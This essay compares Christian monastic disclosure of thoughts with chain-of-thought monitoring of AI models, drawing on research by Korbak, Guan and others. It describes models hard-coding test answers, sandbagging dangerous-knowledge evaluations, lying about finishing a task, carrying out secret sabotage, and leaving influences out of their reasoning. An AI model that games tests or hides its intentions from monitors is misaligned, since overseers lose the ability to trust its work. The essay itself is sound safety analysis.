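# Full disclosure of thoughts in spiritual direction, and what it suggests for monitoring AI reasoning

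## What had to be disclosed, and what is a chain of thought?

Disclosure of thoughts, or *exagoreusis* in Greek, is a Christian monastic practice in which a monk or nun tells an experienced elder what passes through his or her mind, whether or not any of it is sinful. It took shape among the monks of Egypt in the fourth century and spread through Greek and Latin monasteries. It survives today in Orthodox monasteries and, within legal limits, in Catholic religious orders. In the mid-2020s, AI companies began doing something loosely similar. Their models write out reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI models read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Both practices rest on the hope that reading thoughts will reveal trouble that would show up in actions too late or never. Monks encountered the difficulties of this approach first and wrote a good deal about them.

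### A monk and an elder

Around the year 380, a typical young monk at Scetis, a settlement of hermits in the desert west of the Nile delta, lived in a one-room hut, where he prayed, fasted and plaited rope. When something occupied his mind, he walked to the hut of an older monk, whom he called *abba* (father), and said it aloud. The Benedictine historian Columba Stewart, in *Radical honesty about the self*, gives examples of what he might say: he envied someone, he wished he could see his parents, he thought a lot about the happiness of the saints, his attention wandered from his prayers, and he wondered whether he would ever be a real monk. Most of these thoughts were not sins, but the monk had to disclose them all because he lacked the skill to sort them. Women lived this way too, with an *amma* as the elder, but hardly any of their stories survive.

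The elders' replies were short. In one story from the Monastery of Christ in the Desert's *Sayings & Stories of the Desert Fathers*, a brother complains that he eats, drinks and sleeps heedlessly, is always full of bad thoughts, and drifts from one task to another. The old man tells him to sit in his cell, do what he can and not be troubled. A monk named Paphnutius walked twelve miles twice a month to tell an elder his thoughts and, as Stewart relates, was told every time not to judge himself.

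Disclosing thoughts twice a month was one practice among several. In *Pozasakramentalna praktyka wyjawiania myśli w źródłach wczesnego monastycyzmu bizantyjskiego*, a study of disclosure in early Byzantine monasticism, the canon lawyer Marcin Bider (2021) puts the frequency anywhere from several times a day to rarely. Stewart thinks beginners disclosed their thoughts daily or more often.

An elder's standing came from experience and did not require church office. Antony, the model for later monastic elders, was never a priest. Worldly rank didn't count for much either. Wilson-Hartgrove (2024) retells a story in which Arsenius, a highly educated man of senatorial rank, consults an Egyptian peasant monk about his own thoughts.

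"Thought" here translates *logismos*, which had a narrower sense than the English word. Bider explains that for Evagrius of Pontus, the fourth-century monk who did most to turn desert experience into theory, a *logismos* was a thought that gradually takes over the mind, the heart and the will until it becomes a passion, meaning a sick and slavish attachment to some thing or person. Evagrius listed eight: gluttony, lust, avarice, sadness, anger, *acedia* (a listless disgust with the monastic life), vainglory and pride. The theory explains why monks took thoughts to an elder and often handled plain misdeeds themselves. Abba Poemen, one of the most quoted elders, held that a monk should cut off a visible fault at once, but that thoughts were elusive enough to need someone else to examine them.

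Sources differ on how much "all one's thoughts" included. Bider's definition covers every inner movement, but he adds that the practice concerned thoughts that kept returning or would not leave. In a saying quoted in Patheos' *We Must Transcend Ourselves* (2017), Antony goes much further, holding that a monk should, if possible, tell his elders how many steps he takes and even how many drops of water he swallows in his cell. Nobody could have done that literally. A disciple could report only the thoughts that persisted, but he would then have to decide which ones those were, and he is the person least able to do so.

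The evidence is also patchy. The historian Benedicta Ward, in *Spiritual direction in the Desert Fathers*, calls "spiritual direction" an anachronism for these people. The disciple asked for "a word", received a sentence or nothing, and went away to live by it. The sayings are fragments that were retold many times, and Ward warns against giving them a coherence they do not have. In one story she finds especially true to the desert, Macarius, a leading elder of Scetis, settles two young strangers in a hut and leaves them alone for three years. Stewart reads the same story as an exception. In the version he quotes, Macarius worries that people come from far away to consult him while these two neighbours never ask about their thoughts. That worry makes sense only if disciples normally came, so Stewart is probably right on this point. Ward's caution still applies to any claim that the hermits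 had a uniform system.

Large communities had something closer to a system. John Cassian had lived among the Egyptian monks and wrote for monasteries in southern Gaul early in the fifth century. His *Institutes (Book IV)* describes how a newcomer spends a year looking after guests under one elder, then passes to another who has charge of ten juniors. The juniors learn to disclose any troubling thought as soon as it arises, and to accept the elder's judgment of whether it is good or bad over their own. They must disclose conduct as well. In Cassian's *Conference 2*, an elder named Moses asks for "not only what you do but also what you think". Ward thinks Cassian's dialogues are literary constructions, further from the desert than the fragments, but much of the Latin West learned the practice from them.

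### How it differs from confession

Disclosure of thoughts differed from sacramental confession, though readers who know Catholic or Orthodox confession will tend to picture that. *Confession, Auricular*, an encyclopedia article, defines sacramental confession as telling personal sins to an authorised priest in order to obtain absolution. Disclosure of thoughts required no priest, did not end in absolution, and dealt largely with things that were not sins.

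The contrast was sharper in the fourth century, because the church dealt with grave sin through public penance (*exomologesis*), which was rare and severe. The bishop and theologian Kallistos Ware notes in *Approaching Christ the Physician* (2004) that Gregory of Nyssa's penalty for sex outside marriage was nine years without communion, and Basil's was seven. According to Bider, even after being reconciled, a penitent could not marry or become a priest. People hoped never to go through public penance. Disclosure was regular and private, and it did not directly involve the church hierarchy.

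Penance and the disclosure of thoughts also differed in timing. In Ware's account, penance deals with sin after it has happened, while the monk who tells his thoughts hopes to avoid it. Abba Isaias, who lived at Scetis and later at Gaza, told monks to ask about their thoughts before acting on them.

The practices later became more alike. As congregations grew, airing a member's sins in public became a scandal, so penance moved into a private meeting with the bishop, and then with priests he delegated. Priests who met penitents alone began to offer counsel as well as penalties, much as an elder did. Ware insists that the two practices never fully merged, and monks who are not priests still hear thoughts on Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in northern Greece.

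### A short chronology

- In fourth-century Egypt, hermits and monks in communities made telling one's thoughts to an elder an ordinary part of a beginner's training.
- Basil of Caesarea (died 379), a bishop in what is now central Turkey, wrote the practice into his monastic rules, which ask the brethren to reveal the secrets of their hearts to the superior.
- Cassian carried the Egyptian teaching into Latin in the early fifth century.
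- Benedict, whose sixth-century Rule became the standard for Western monks, widened the matter, in the reading of Dee, in *Manifestation of Conscience*, from faults and bad inclinations to every aspiration towards a better observance.
- Barsanuphius and John, two elders near Gaza in the early sixth century, answered disciples by letter, and their correspondence survives.
- John Climacus, abbot of Sinai in the seventh century, compared undisclosed thoughts to eggs in warm dung, which are bound to hatch.
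- Ignatius of Loyola (1491–1556) and the first legislators of the Jesuits turned the practice into a regulated account of conscience, which a member gives to his superior.
- Rome later reversed the drift towards compulsion: a decree of 1890 ended obligatory disclosure in lay religious communities, and canon law now forbids superiors to induce it in any religious institute.

The last two entries reflect a change in the purpose of disclosure. Dee argues that for the first thousand years, disclosure served only the progress of the person who made it. In the thirteenth century, the Franciscan theologian Bonaventure wrote that superiors ought to know their subjects' inner dispositions, which they could use to share out burdens according to each person's strength. From then on, a disclosure could serve the institution as well as the person who made it, which is much closer to the position of an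 AI company reading its models' reasoning.

### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. To choose the next token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of computing layers, which limits how many steps it can perform one after another before choosing. When a hard problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result and start the next pass from it, much as a person does when multiplying two long numbers on paper. The resulting text is the chain of thought. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, calls it a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

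The notes are readable partly by luck. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons why reading them works. The first is the necessity just described, that today's architecture forces models to reason in text on difficult tasks. The second is that models are bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when instructed to. Neither is guaranteed to hold. The first also applies only to hard tasks, so a model can do something simple and harmful without writing about it. Many of the experts interviewed for the UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of oversight* (2026) looked to training for oversight as a future pillar as the monitorability that depends on necessity degrades.

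Models can write step-by-step reasoning without special training, but reinforcement learning makes them good at it. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Often the score depends only on the result, such as whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests. The reasoning changes anyway, because the procedure makes whatever passages came before a success more likely, whether or not they make good sense to a reader. This is one way reasoning could drift from legible English, a threat Korbak lists.

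Korbak also warns of pressure on the reasoning itself, which can be direct or indirect. The pressure is direct when the grader reads the reasoning and lowers the score for mentioning cheating, for example. A model can then raise its score by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. The pressure is indirect when the grader sees only the final answer. If training rewards answers that look careful and agreeable, the habit may spread to the reasoning, since one model writes both. But there is also a safety argument for grading the reasoning. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concedes that supervising the reasoning process might prove the right approach even if it makes monitoring somewhat less effective.

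A monitor is the person or system that reads a model's reasoning. For any widely used model, it has to be mostly another AI model, because there is far too much reasoning for humans to read. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, say the monitor reads the steps the model writes and, if they express a worrying intention, intervenes before the model acts. Abba Isaias also wanted thoughts to be examined before they were acted on. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by more than forty researchers from rival companies, universities and institutes, makes the general case for the method. It recommends using the method alongside other safeguards and concedes that monitors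 will miss some misbehaviour.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

Two properties of a chain of thought, faithfulness and monitorability, are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the extent to which the written reasoning states what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of the model's behaviour from what it can observe.

A model's reasoning can be unfaithful about its motive and still reveal its plan to a monitor. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a function that calculates delivery dates, and remarks that short code is welcome. The model writes in its reasoning that a general repair would be long, that the test file checks only three dates, and that returning those three dates directly will pass the tests and suit the developer's wish for short code. It then does exactly that. Researchers run the task another hundred times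 without the remark about short code, and the model returns the three dates just as often. The wish for short code was evidently not the cause. A more likely cause is earlier training that rewarded passing tests, which the reasoning never mentions. The reasoning is therefore unfaithful about the motive, but a monitor looking for cheating on tests can still catch it easily because the model wrote out its plan.

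If the monitor had been trying to find out *why* the model cheats, the same text would have misled it. Monitorability therefore depends on both the property in question and the reader, and the same reasoning can reveal one property while hiding another. A chain of thought written in private abbreviations might also track the model's computation closely but be useless to any reader.

Researchers can measure monitorability without settling what actually went on inside the model. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), use three kinds of test. An intervention test changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect on the answer by reading the reasoning. A process test checks whether the reasoning shows the steps that a solution requires. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can identify a fact about the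 result, such as whether the model completed a secret harmful side task. Guan and colleagues found that the leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length could match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it would use more computation overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor its further reasoning also helped.

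In these terms, Cassian's elders asked mainly for monitorability. The junior had to bring his thoughts to the elder, who would judge them. He did not have to know where a thought came from or whether it was good, and Cassian expected him to be wrong if he guessed. It was therefore more dangerous for the junior to leave something out than to misunderstand himself.

A model's chain of thought differs in kind from the monk's disclosure, though, because the monk is speaking to somebody. The chain of thought is working text that somebody else reads, more like a notebook than a conversation. A model's answer to a follow-up question is closer to what the monk does, and so is a model confession, a separate report the model writes on whether it broke its instructions.

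### Three problems in common

Concealment is the most obvious problem. Cassian held that the devil could not ruin a junior without first persuading him, through pride or shame, to hide his thoughts, so the junior was protected only if he disclosed all of them. Monitoring a model also depends on full disclosure. If the model leaves the decisive step out of its text, the monitor will fail however well it reads, and a model can omit that step without anything like shame or intent.

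Performance is harder to detect because the person does disclose something, but shapes it to please or satisfy the hearer. Stewart cites an anonymous desert saying against choosing an elder to one's own taste, since the elder then ends up obeying the disciple. Training can fit a model's reasoning to the hearer's taste. Once a grader rewards reasoning that reads well, the monitor may be reading text fitted to a reader much like itself.

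Disclosing a thought can also change it. In Cassian's *Conference 2*, Moses teaches that a wrong thought grows weaker the moment the monk reveals it, before the elder has given any verdict. This was a large part of why the monks disclosed their thoughts, since they wanted to be rid of them and had little use for an accurate record afterwards. A model's written reasoning also affects what follows, because every later token depends on the text already there. But a developer who reads it usually wants evidence of what the model would otherwise have done, and the kind of influence the elders saw as a cure can make that evidence unreliable.

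## Why ask for thoughts as well as deeds?

An elder who asked only about deeds would have missed most of what went wrong in a hermit's life, because on most days the hermit did nothing visibly wrong. Evagrius explains in his *Praktikos*, a handbook of a hundred short chapters on the ascetic life (published in English in Kalvesmaki's *Guide to Evagrius Ponticus*), that demons fight people in the world mostly by means of things. Monks in the desert have few things, so the demons use thoughts instead. He considered this the harder war, because it is easier to sin in intention than in deed.

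### Catching a thought early

Elders also wanted to hear about a thought while a small remedy would still work. Climacus compared undisclosed thoughts to eggs in dung, saying that they "hatch out and proceed to action" on their own. In one case Evagrius describes, an older monk cured a brother troubled by fantasies at night simply by having him fast and look after the sick.

Beginners were also bad judges of themselves. Climacus had watched men pray with all their soul for people they loved, convinced that they were obeying the law of love when they were moved by lust. Other monks ate and talked with women, noticed no bad thoughts at the time, decided they were safe, and fell later, alone in their cells. Climacus thought only the perfect could tell without error whether a thought came from themselves, from God or from demons. Dorotheus of Gaza, a sixth-century monk, describes a slower failure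 in a passage that *abba dorotheus on presumptuousness* (2013) reproduces. A monk without a guide starts out zealous in fasting and vigils, cools little by little, and withers like a leaf without noticing.

Poemen wanted monks to consult someone about their thoughts but not about their visible faults. A monk who has eaten a second loaf knows what he did and knows he should stop, so an elder can add little. But a monk praying for a friend may be wrong about what he is doing. Being honest will not correct the mistake, because he believes his own account, so he needs somebody else's judgment.

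Some elders expected a monk to manage even his thoughts alone. Martinus, in *Vitae Patrum*, records Abba Sisois telling a brother to cut off a passion the moment it arises in his heart. That advice works for someone who recognises the passion when it arises, but Climacus's praying men did not recognise theirs.

### What the list of eight was for

Evagrius used his list of eight thoughts, from gluttony to pride, more as a physician uses a list of diseases than as a list of sins. He wrote for monks observing themselves, who were to note which thoughts grew or faded, at what hours, and in what order. But the list, which Gregory the Great later helped to turn into the deadly sins, was at least as useful to the person listening to the monk. Cassian makes the medical comparison in *What the elders relate to the juniors*, arguing that nobody can apply the right remedy until someone has explained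 the kinds of sin and traced their causes. The elders did this in talks to the younger monks, who often recognised themselves in the descriptions.

The descriptions mattered because a thought often does not resemble its name. In Evagrius's account, the thought of gluttony comes to a fasting monk as worry about his health. He pictures his stomach, liver and spleen failing, a long illness and no doctor nearby. *Acedia* makes the sun seem to stand still between about ten in the morning and two in the afternoon, and the monk keeps looking out of the window for visitors. *From First Movements to the Seven Cardinal Sins*, a chapter on the Stoic background of these ideas, retells Evagrius's best example. A monk devoted to poverty thinks of raising money for the poor. He then thinks of the wealthy ladies he knows who would help, the people who would admire him, and the church post he might get, whose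 present holder is about to die. The first thought is charitable on its own, but an elder who knew the list would ask what came next and find avarice leading to vainglory.

Mislabelling a thought could also do harm. Evagrius warns that an angry monk will want to withdraw from company, which stops him from settling the quarrel, while a lustful monk will feel sociable. Each should do the opposite. An elder who mistook anger for lust would therefore send the monk off to be alone and make him worse.

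Even some who used the list criticized it. Climacus sometimes counts eight passions and sometimes seven. *John Climacus and the Spiritual Tradition of the IV-VII centuries* (Kordochkin, 2003) explains this by citing Climacus's own remark that the passions have no order or reason. An elder could use the list as a set of questions, but he could not expect each thought to fit one heading.

### From suggestion to settled passion

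The elder used the eight thoughts to identify what kind of trouble a monk was in, but he also had to know how far it had gone. Climacus took a scale of six stages from earlier writers, chiefly Mark the Monk, a fifth-century author on asceticism. Suppose a monk sells his baskets and it occurs to him that he could keep back one coin. At this stage the thought is only a suggestion. He then turns the idea over, thinking that he will grow old, his hands will fail, and he will hate having to beg, but he still hasn't agreed to anything. If he warms to the plan and settles on it, he has consented, even if he hasn't yet taken the coin. Eventually he may go into every sale looking for what he can keep.

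| Stage | What happens | How Climacus judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion (*prosbolē*) | An image of something enters the heart for the first time | Without sin |
| Converse (*syndyasmos*) | The monk engages with the image, with or without passion | Not always without sin |
| Consent (*synkatathesis*) | The soul bends towards it with delight | Sinful or not, depending on the monk's state |
| Captivity (*aichmalōsia*) | The thought carries the heart away by force, or stays and ruins its good order | Depends on the subject, and on whether he was at prayer |
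| Struggle (*palē*) | The monk fights back with equal force, and wins or loses as his soul desires | Earns a crown or a punishment |
| Passion (*pathos*) | The thought has lodged so long that it has become a habit | Always condemned |

Evagrius draws a simpler line. A monk's temptation is a thought, and his sin is consenting to the forbidden pleasure of that thought. He draws the line there because, he says, we cannot control whether the eight thoughts disturb us, but we can control whether they linger and stir up passions. *From First Movements to the Seven Cardinal Sins* traces this to the Stoics, who distinguished an emotion, which begins when the mind assents, from the involuntary jolt that comes before it, such as turning pale at a sudden noise. The distinction probably also made disclosure easier, since a beginner who believed that merely having a thought made him guilty would have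 had a strong motive to keep it to himself. Evagrius does not offer this as a reason.

Climacus's table is harder to apply than Evagrius's rule. Converse can already be sinful, consent can be innocent, and only settled passion is condemned in every case. He also says that the same sin can bring one person a hundred times the condemnation it brings another, depending on character, place and progress. The monks disagreed about the sequence too. Kordochkin describes a treatise once credited to Ephrem the Syrian that puts struggle after passion, and Maximus the Confessor, a contemporary of Climacus, puts assent after the emotion. *From First Movements to the Seven Cardinal Sins* criticizes Evagrius's successors for multiplying the stages "far beyond necessity", which seems fair. Someone listening to a beginner mostly needs to know whether the thought merely arrived, whether the beginner agreed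 to it, and whether it has become a habit.

### Why a model's intentions may show

Developers read a model's reasoning for much the same reasons. An AI agent can delete files or send money within seconds of deciding to, so a monitor that checks only deeds may catch the harm too late. Many bad deeds also look ordinary from outside. If a model deliberately fails an exam on dangerous knowledge, its answers look like those of a model that doesn't know the material.

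*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues, explains why a model's intentions might be found in its reasoning. Training usually scores only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues then give two separate reasons to think it often will.

One reason to monitor a model's written reasoning is necessity, since today's models have to write out their intermediate steps on hard tasks. If the gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, take long planning, then some of that planning has to appear in the text. People can usually read it, because models learned from human language and tend to use their notes as a person would. The other reason is propensity, since models tend to write down their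 plans even when they could manage without doing so. Models caught cheating have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 Baker and colleagues detected cheating on coding tasks very reliably by monitoring models' reasoning.

Necessity is more valuable than propensity, and the elders had nothing like it. A monk could plan a theft without saying a word, so they depended entirely on his willingness to speak. Propensity is closer to that willingness, and a change in training could weaken it. Korbak and colleagues admit that they do not know how much of monitoring's success so far is due to each. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

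In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues demonstrated a further gap in the necessity argument: a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer, yet leave out of that reasoning facts that influenced the answer. They gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families hard classification tasks, and counted the reasoning as necessary only when the model had less than a one per cent chance of reaching the same answer without it. They then removed single facts about a case to see which had influenced the answer. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

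This can happen because a task may require written reasoning even though some influences on the answer never have to appear in it. A model may need many lines to work through the laboratory values, while the patient's sex biases the result in a single step. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the monitored behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps. If they are right, a model's need to write out its reasoning protects fairly well against elaborate plots but poorly against prejudice.

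### Testing whether the reasoning helps

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) used 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments to measure how much a monitor gains from reading a model's thoughts as well as its actions. Some evaluations use coding problems that nobody can solve honestly, for instance because the required running time is impossible, so a model whose code passes the tests must have tampered with them. Others remove the image or tools a task depends on to test whether the model lies about having finished. In another, the model reads that showing advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons will stop its deployment, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose.

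Guan and colleagues gave the monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, only the model's actions (the tool calls, their results and the final answer), only its reasoning, or everything. Monitors that read only the reasoning easily beat those that saw only the actions, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. A weak monitor given more time to think also improved faster if it could read the reasoning.

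To compare these conditions they needed a score. They chose one called g-mean², which is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good runs that it lets pass. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves in another 100. The monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs and passes 95 of the honest ones:

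g-mean² = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score also doesn't change when cheating becomes rarer, which matters when comparing a model that cheats often with one that seldom does. With 100 cheating runs and 10,000 honest ones, the same monitor's g-mean² is still 0.855. F1, a more common measure, falls from 0.92 to 0.26, because the monitor now raises 500 false alarms against 90 correct ones. But F1 gives a better idea of the workload for a developer who has to look into all 590 alarms.

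The score needs an adjustment when the question is why a model did something. In one of the study's examples, a model guesses among four options and picks option D a quarter of the time. When given a hint that the answer is D, it picks D 85 per cent of the time. The hint must account for at least the 60-point difference, or about 71 per cent of the D answers (0.60 ÷ 0.85). Nobody can tell which D answers those are, so a monitor gets full marks on true positives if it flags at least 71 per cent of all of them. This is lenient, because the model actually follows the hint in 80 per cent of runs, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks.

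The advantage of reading thoughts varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was the hardest of the tested models to monitor from its reasoning, though it was relatively easy to monitor from its actions. Monitors also missed real cases where the model lied about broken tools, probably because such short lies take no planning. OpenAI reports very low scores on a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is flattering the user. Because every monitor was an OpenAI model, OpenAI's own models may have seemed easier to monitor than they would have with another developer's monitors.

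The measurement has needed one correction. Late in one training run, the model's reasoning seemed to reveal much less about deliberate failure. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the drop to noise in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The model had largely stopped failing on purpose, and the monitor was being marked down for finding no motive behind accidental mistakes. They now use one part of the samples to check that an effect exists and the rest to score the monitor. They also released many of the tests, which others have begun to use, including in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

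### When a model considers cheating and then does not

In the earlier example, a model has to repair a function for delivery dates and finds that the tests check only three dates. In one run, it writes that it could return those three dates directly, but that this would leave the developer with a broken function, so it will do the repair properly. In another run, it decides to return the three dates and drafts the code. It then suspects that somebody will run hidden tests, so it does the repair properly and ends with the same code as in the first run.

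*Monitoring Monitorability* would score an alarm in either case as false, because its intervention tests count any alarm as false when the behaviour in question did not follow. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which builds on the same method, likewise leaves out cases where something in the prompt changed the model's reasoning but not the outcome. A fair test needs evidence of what happened from some source other than the reasoning, or it would be grading the monitor against the text the monitor has just read. But the rule produced odd results in two of the sabotage tests, where monitors often raised the alarm when a model tried and failed to carry out its secret task. The labels counted these alarms as false positives, and Guan and colleagues had to filter some of them out.

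Evagrius's line between suggestion and consent gives a better answer here. In the first run the cheat was only a suggestion, and the model turned it down for the right reason. In the second run the model consented to the cheat and held back only because it might be caught. A monitor should flag the second run but not the first. It should also flag the failed sabotage, since failing does not undo the consent. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning can give early warning of a model's goals "even if the model takes no misaligned actions".

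An elder blamed a monk only for what came after a suggestion, but he heard the suggestions too. A developer has an extra reason to keep a record of suggestions, because the same model runs thousands of times. If it considers cheating in half its runs and rejects the idea in nearly all of those, the refusals are reassuring about those runs but also a sign that it might cheat in others. In *Which Thoughts Should Be Confessed*, Barsanuphius and John offer a workable rule for using such a record. John tells a monk to ask only about thoughts that stay and tempt him, not every thought that passes, just as a man shrugs off insults but goes to the magistrate if someone assaults him. A developer following this rule would ignore a stray mention of cheating and investigate one that keeps coming back across tasks.

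Raising an alarm also differs from punishing. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think without being punished, just as people aren't punished for "thought crimes". Evagrius would not have gone that far, since he held that a monk who consented to a bad thought had sinned even if he never acted on it. A developer can flag consent in a model's reasoning to stop an action or start an inquiry, without using the flag as a training signal.

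The monks' line is hard to borrow because a monitor has to find consent in a text. Climacus defined consent partly by the delight that comes with it, which a monk could feel and report. Nobody knows whether anything in a model corresponds to that delight, and a model can write that it will not cheat and then cheat. So a monitor should give more weight to steps towards the cheat, such as looking up the three dates or drafting the code that returns them, than to the model's statements about what it has decided.

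## How were thoughts concealed, and how was it noticed?

An elder could judge only the thoughts a disciple told him, and disciples often kept something back. Some said nothing, while others described their trouble as somebody else's or took it to whichever elder seemed likely to be the most lenient. In most of the surviving stories the truth came out, so they probably make concealment look easier to detect than it was.

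### Three years of visits to Zeno

The fullest account of silence comes from an unnamed monk whose story Stewart quotes. As a young man he had a passion he could not master, and he had heard that an elder named Zeno had healed many people. He told himself that he already knew the cure from his reading and that speaking would only scandalise the old man. He blamed the devil for both arguments. When he got ready to go, the temptation eased and he stayed at home. Once he had given up the idea of going, the temptation came back. Often he did reach Zeno, but shame stopped him from speaking.

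He was judging, at the moments when he felt best, whether he needed help. A monk in that position can put off a disclosure for years without deciding to hide anything.

At last he went when nobody else was there. Zeno gave his usual talk about cleansing oneself of impure thoughts, and the monk asked for a blessing and got up to leave. At the door Zeno saw how troubled he looked, tapped him on the chest and asked, "What's the matter? Am I not a man too?" The monk fell at his feet and said there was no use saying it, because Zeno already knew. Zeno told him he had to say it himself. Once he had, Zeno revealed that he had known the monk had been coming for three years with these thoughts and had not let them out. Zeno told him to keep up his prayers and speak ill of no one, and the passion stopped troubling him.

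The monk believed that Zeno had read his heart, but Zeno claimed less than that and never named the passion. He knew that his visitor was holding something back, which an observant person could have worked out from a man who kept coming for three years, asked nothing and left looking miserable. Zeno still needed the monk to tell him what he was hiding.

Stewart explains the elders' patience, which in this case lasted three years, partly by their own experience of the same troubles and partly by their inability to force anyone to speak. Climacus went further, holding that even an elder who could see a disciple's sins by clairvoyance should keep quiet and urge him to tell them, because telling them brings forgiveness and comfort. Poemen was also patient with disciples who flatly denied a fault. He advised against reprimanding them, and preferred to tell them not to lose heart and to be on their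 guard.

Waiting patiently fails if the disciple dies first, and nobody knows how many elders never found out what their disciples had hidden. Wortley's *The Anonymous Sayings* translates a story about an elder known as Paul the Simple, whose disciple fell into various sins without his knowledge. Paul found out only after the disciple had died, when he prayed to learn how he was faring and saw him in a vision, stiff as a shell from head to foot.

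### A question about somebody else

Another monk in Wortley's collection had committed a grave sin and went to an elder to report it. Instead, he asked whether somebody who had a certain kind of thought could be saved, concealing both that he was the sinner and that the sin was a deed. The elder, who lacked discernment, answered that such a person had lost his soul. The monk concluded that if he was lost, he might as well go back to the world.

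On the way he decided to put the same question to an elder named Silvanus, or Sylvanus. Silvanus replied from the Scriptures that this condemnation certainly did not fall on people who merely had such thoughts. This gave the monk hope, and he told Silvanus about the deed as well. Silvanus then showed him, again from the Scriptures, that people who sincerely turn back to God can repent.

Stewart thinks Sylvanus saw through the subterfuge. The text in Wortley is less definite. It describes him as having second sight, but his first answer would also make sense if he had taken the question at face value. Either way, his mildness made the deed easier to admit.

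A hypothetical question lets the speaker test the hearer's reaction before he commits himself, which is why people still ask doctors and lawyers about "a friend". But the hearer can only answer the case he is given. Both elders ruled on a thought when the monk needed a ruling on a deed. If the monk had gone home after Silvanus's first reply, he would have taken false comfort from it.

### Choosing who hears

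A disciple could also tell the whole truth about himself, but to someone he had picked for his leniency. The saying against choosing an elder to one's own taste was a reply to a brother who wanted to find an elder he liked and die with him. The elder first told him drily that he did well to search, and the brother took this as approval. When the elder asked which of the two would be following the other's will, the brother understood and apologised. The twentieth-century scholar Irénée Hausherr, whom Stewart quotes, thought such a disciple was looking for "an accomplice".

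A monk could seek the answer he wanted more subtly by asking several elders. Scetis and the nearby settlement of Nitria had many elders living close together, and monks commonly went from one to the next. Some played one elder's advice off against another's, perhaps without realising it. A young monk once told Arsenius that he was thinking of leaving the desert for a monastery. He had already asked Paphnutius, and then an elder named John, who had modified what Paphnutius said. Arsenius told him to follow their advice and refused to add anything.

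John of Gaza objected to second opinions partly because an elder's advice changes as the disciple's life changes, so another adviser would distort an exchange that had been going on for years. He also believed that God had already spoken through the first elder, and that to ask again was to test God. When a monk consulted both John and Barsanuphius without telling them, John answered that the God of Barsanuphius and the God of John were one. According to *Le discernement spirituel dans les lettres de Barsanuphe et Jean de Gaza*, the two elders regarded self-will as the source of spiritual blindness. A disciple who consults several elders and chooses among their answers is still following his own will, though he appears to have given it up.

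But John's rule seems too strict. The monk who asked about "somebody" would have abandoned the monastic life if he had treated the first answer as God's. Some disciples took a dream or vision to a specialist when their own elder could make nothing of it, and then returned to their elder. Poemen told monks to go only to someone their heart trusted, which required them to choose. It was much harder for a monk to hide behind a second opinion when the second elder knew about the first. Arsenius could refuse to join in because the young monk had told him the whole story.

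### Reluctance as a warning sign

Zeno needed a visitor who kept coming back, whereas Cassian's *Institutes* describes a rule that juniors could apply to themselves at once. If a monk was ashamed to tell a thought to his senior, the Egyptian elders took his shame as "an universal and clear proof" that the thought came from the devil. The rule requires very little skill, because even a beginner who cannot tell good thoughts from bad ones can notice when he would rather not mention something. A stronger wish to hide a thought gives him more reason to tell it.

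Reluctance to disclose a thought is weaker evidence that the thought is bad than the elders believed, because people are ashamed of harmless things too, and also stay quiet because of who is listening. In a chapter of Cassian's *Conferences* headed *A confession of the modesty which made us ashamed*, his companion Germanus explains that the two of them hid bad thoughts after hearing that an elder in Syria had angrily scolded a brother for disclosing his. Their shame came as much from that elder's reaction as from the thoughts themselves. Still, if a kind senior wrongly takes reluctance as a sign of a bad thought, the junior faces nothing worse than an awkward conversation.

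A more serious gap is that Cassian's rule detects only shame, though he blamed concealment on pride as well. Zeno's visitor suffered from both. He was not ashamed of the idea that he had read enough to cure himself, so he could have applied the rule to that idea and found nothing wrong with it.

More than a thousand years later, Ignatius of Loyola made a similar point in *Spiritual Exercises*, his manual for a guided retreat. His thirteenth rule for recognising good and bad movements in the soul compares the enemy to a seducer who wants his words to another man's wife or daughter to stay secret. If she tells her husband or father, the seducer realises he will not succeed. The enemy likewise loses hope when the person he tempts reveals his persuasions to a good confessor, or to another spiritual person who knows his deceits.

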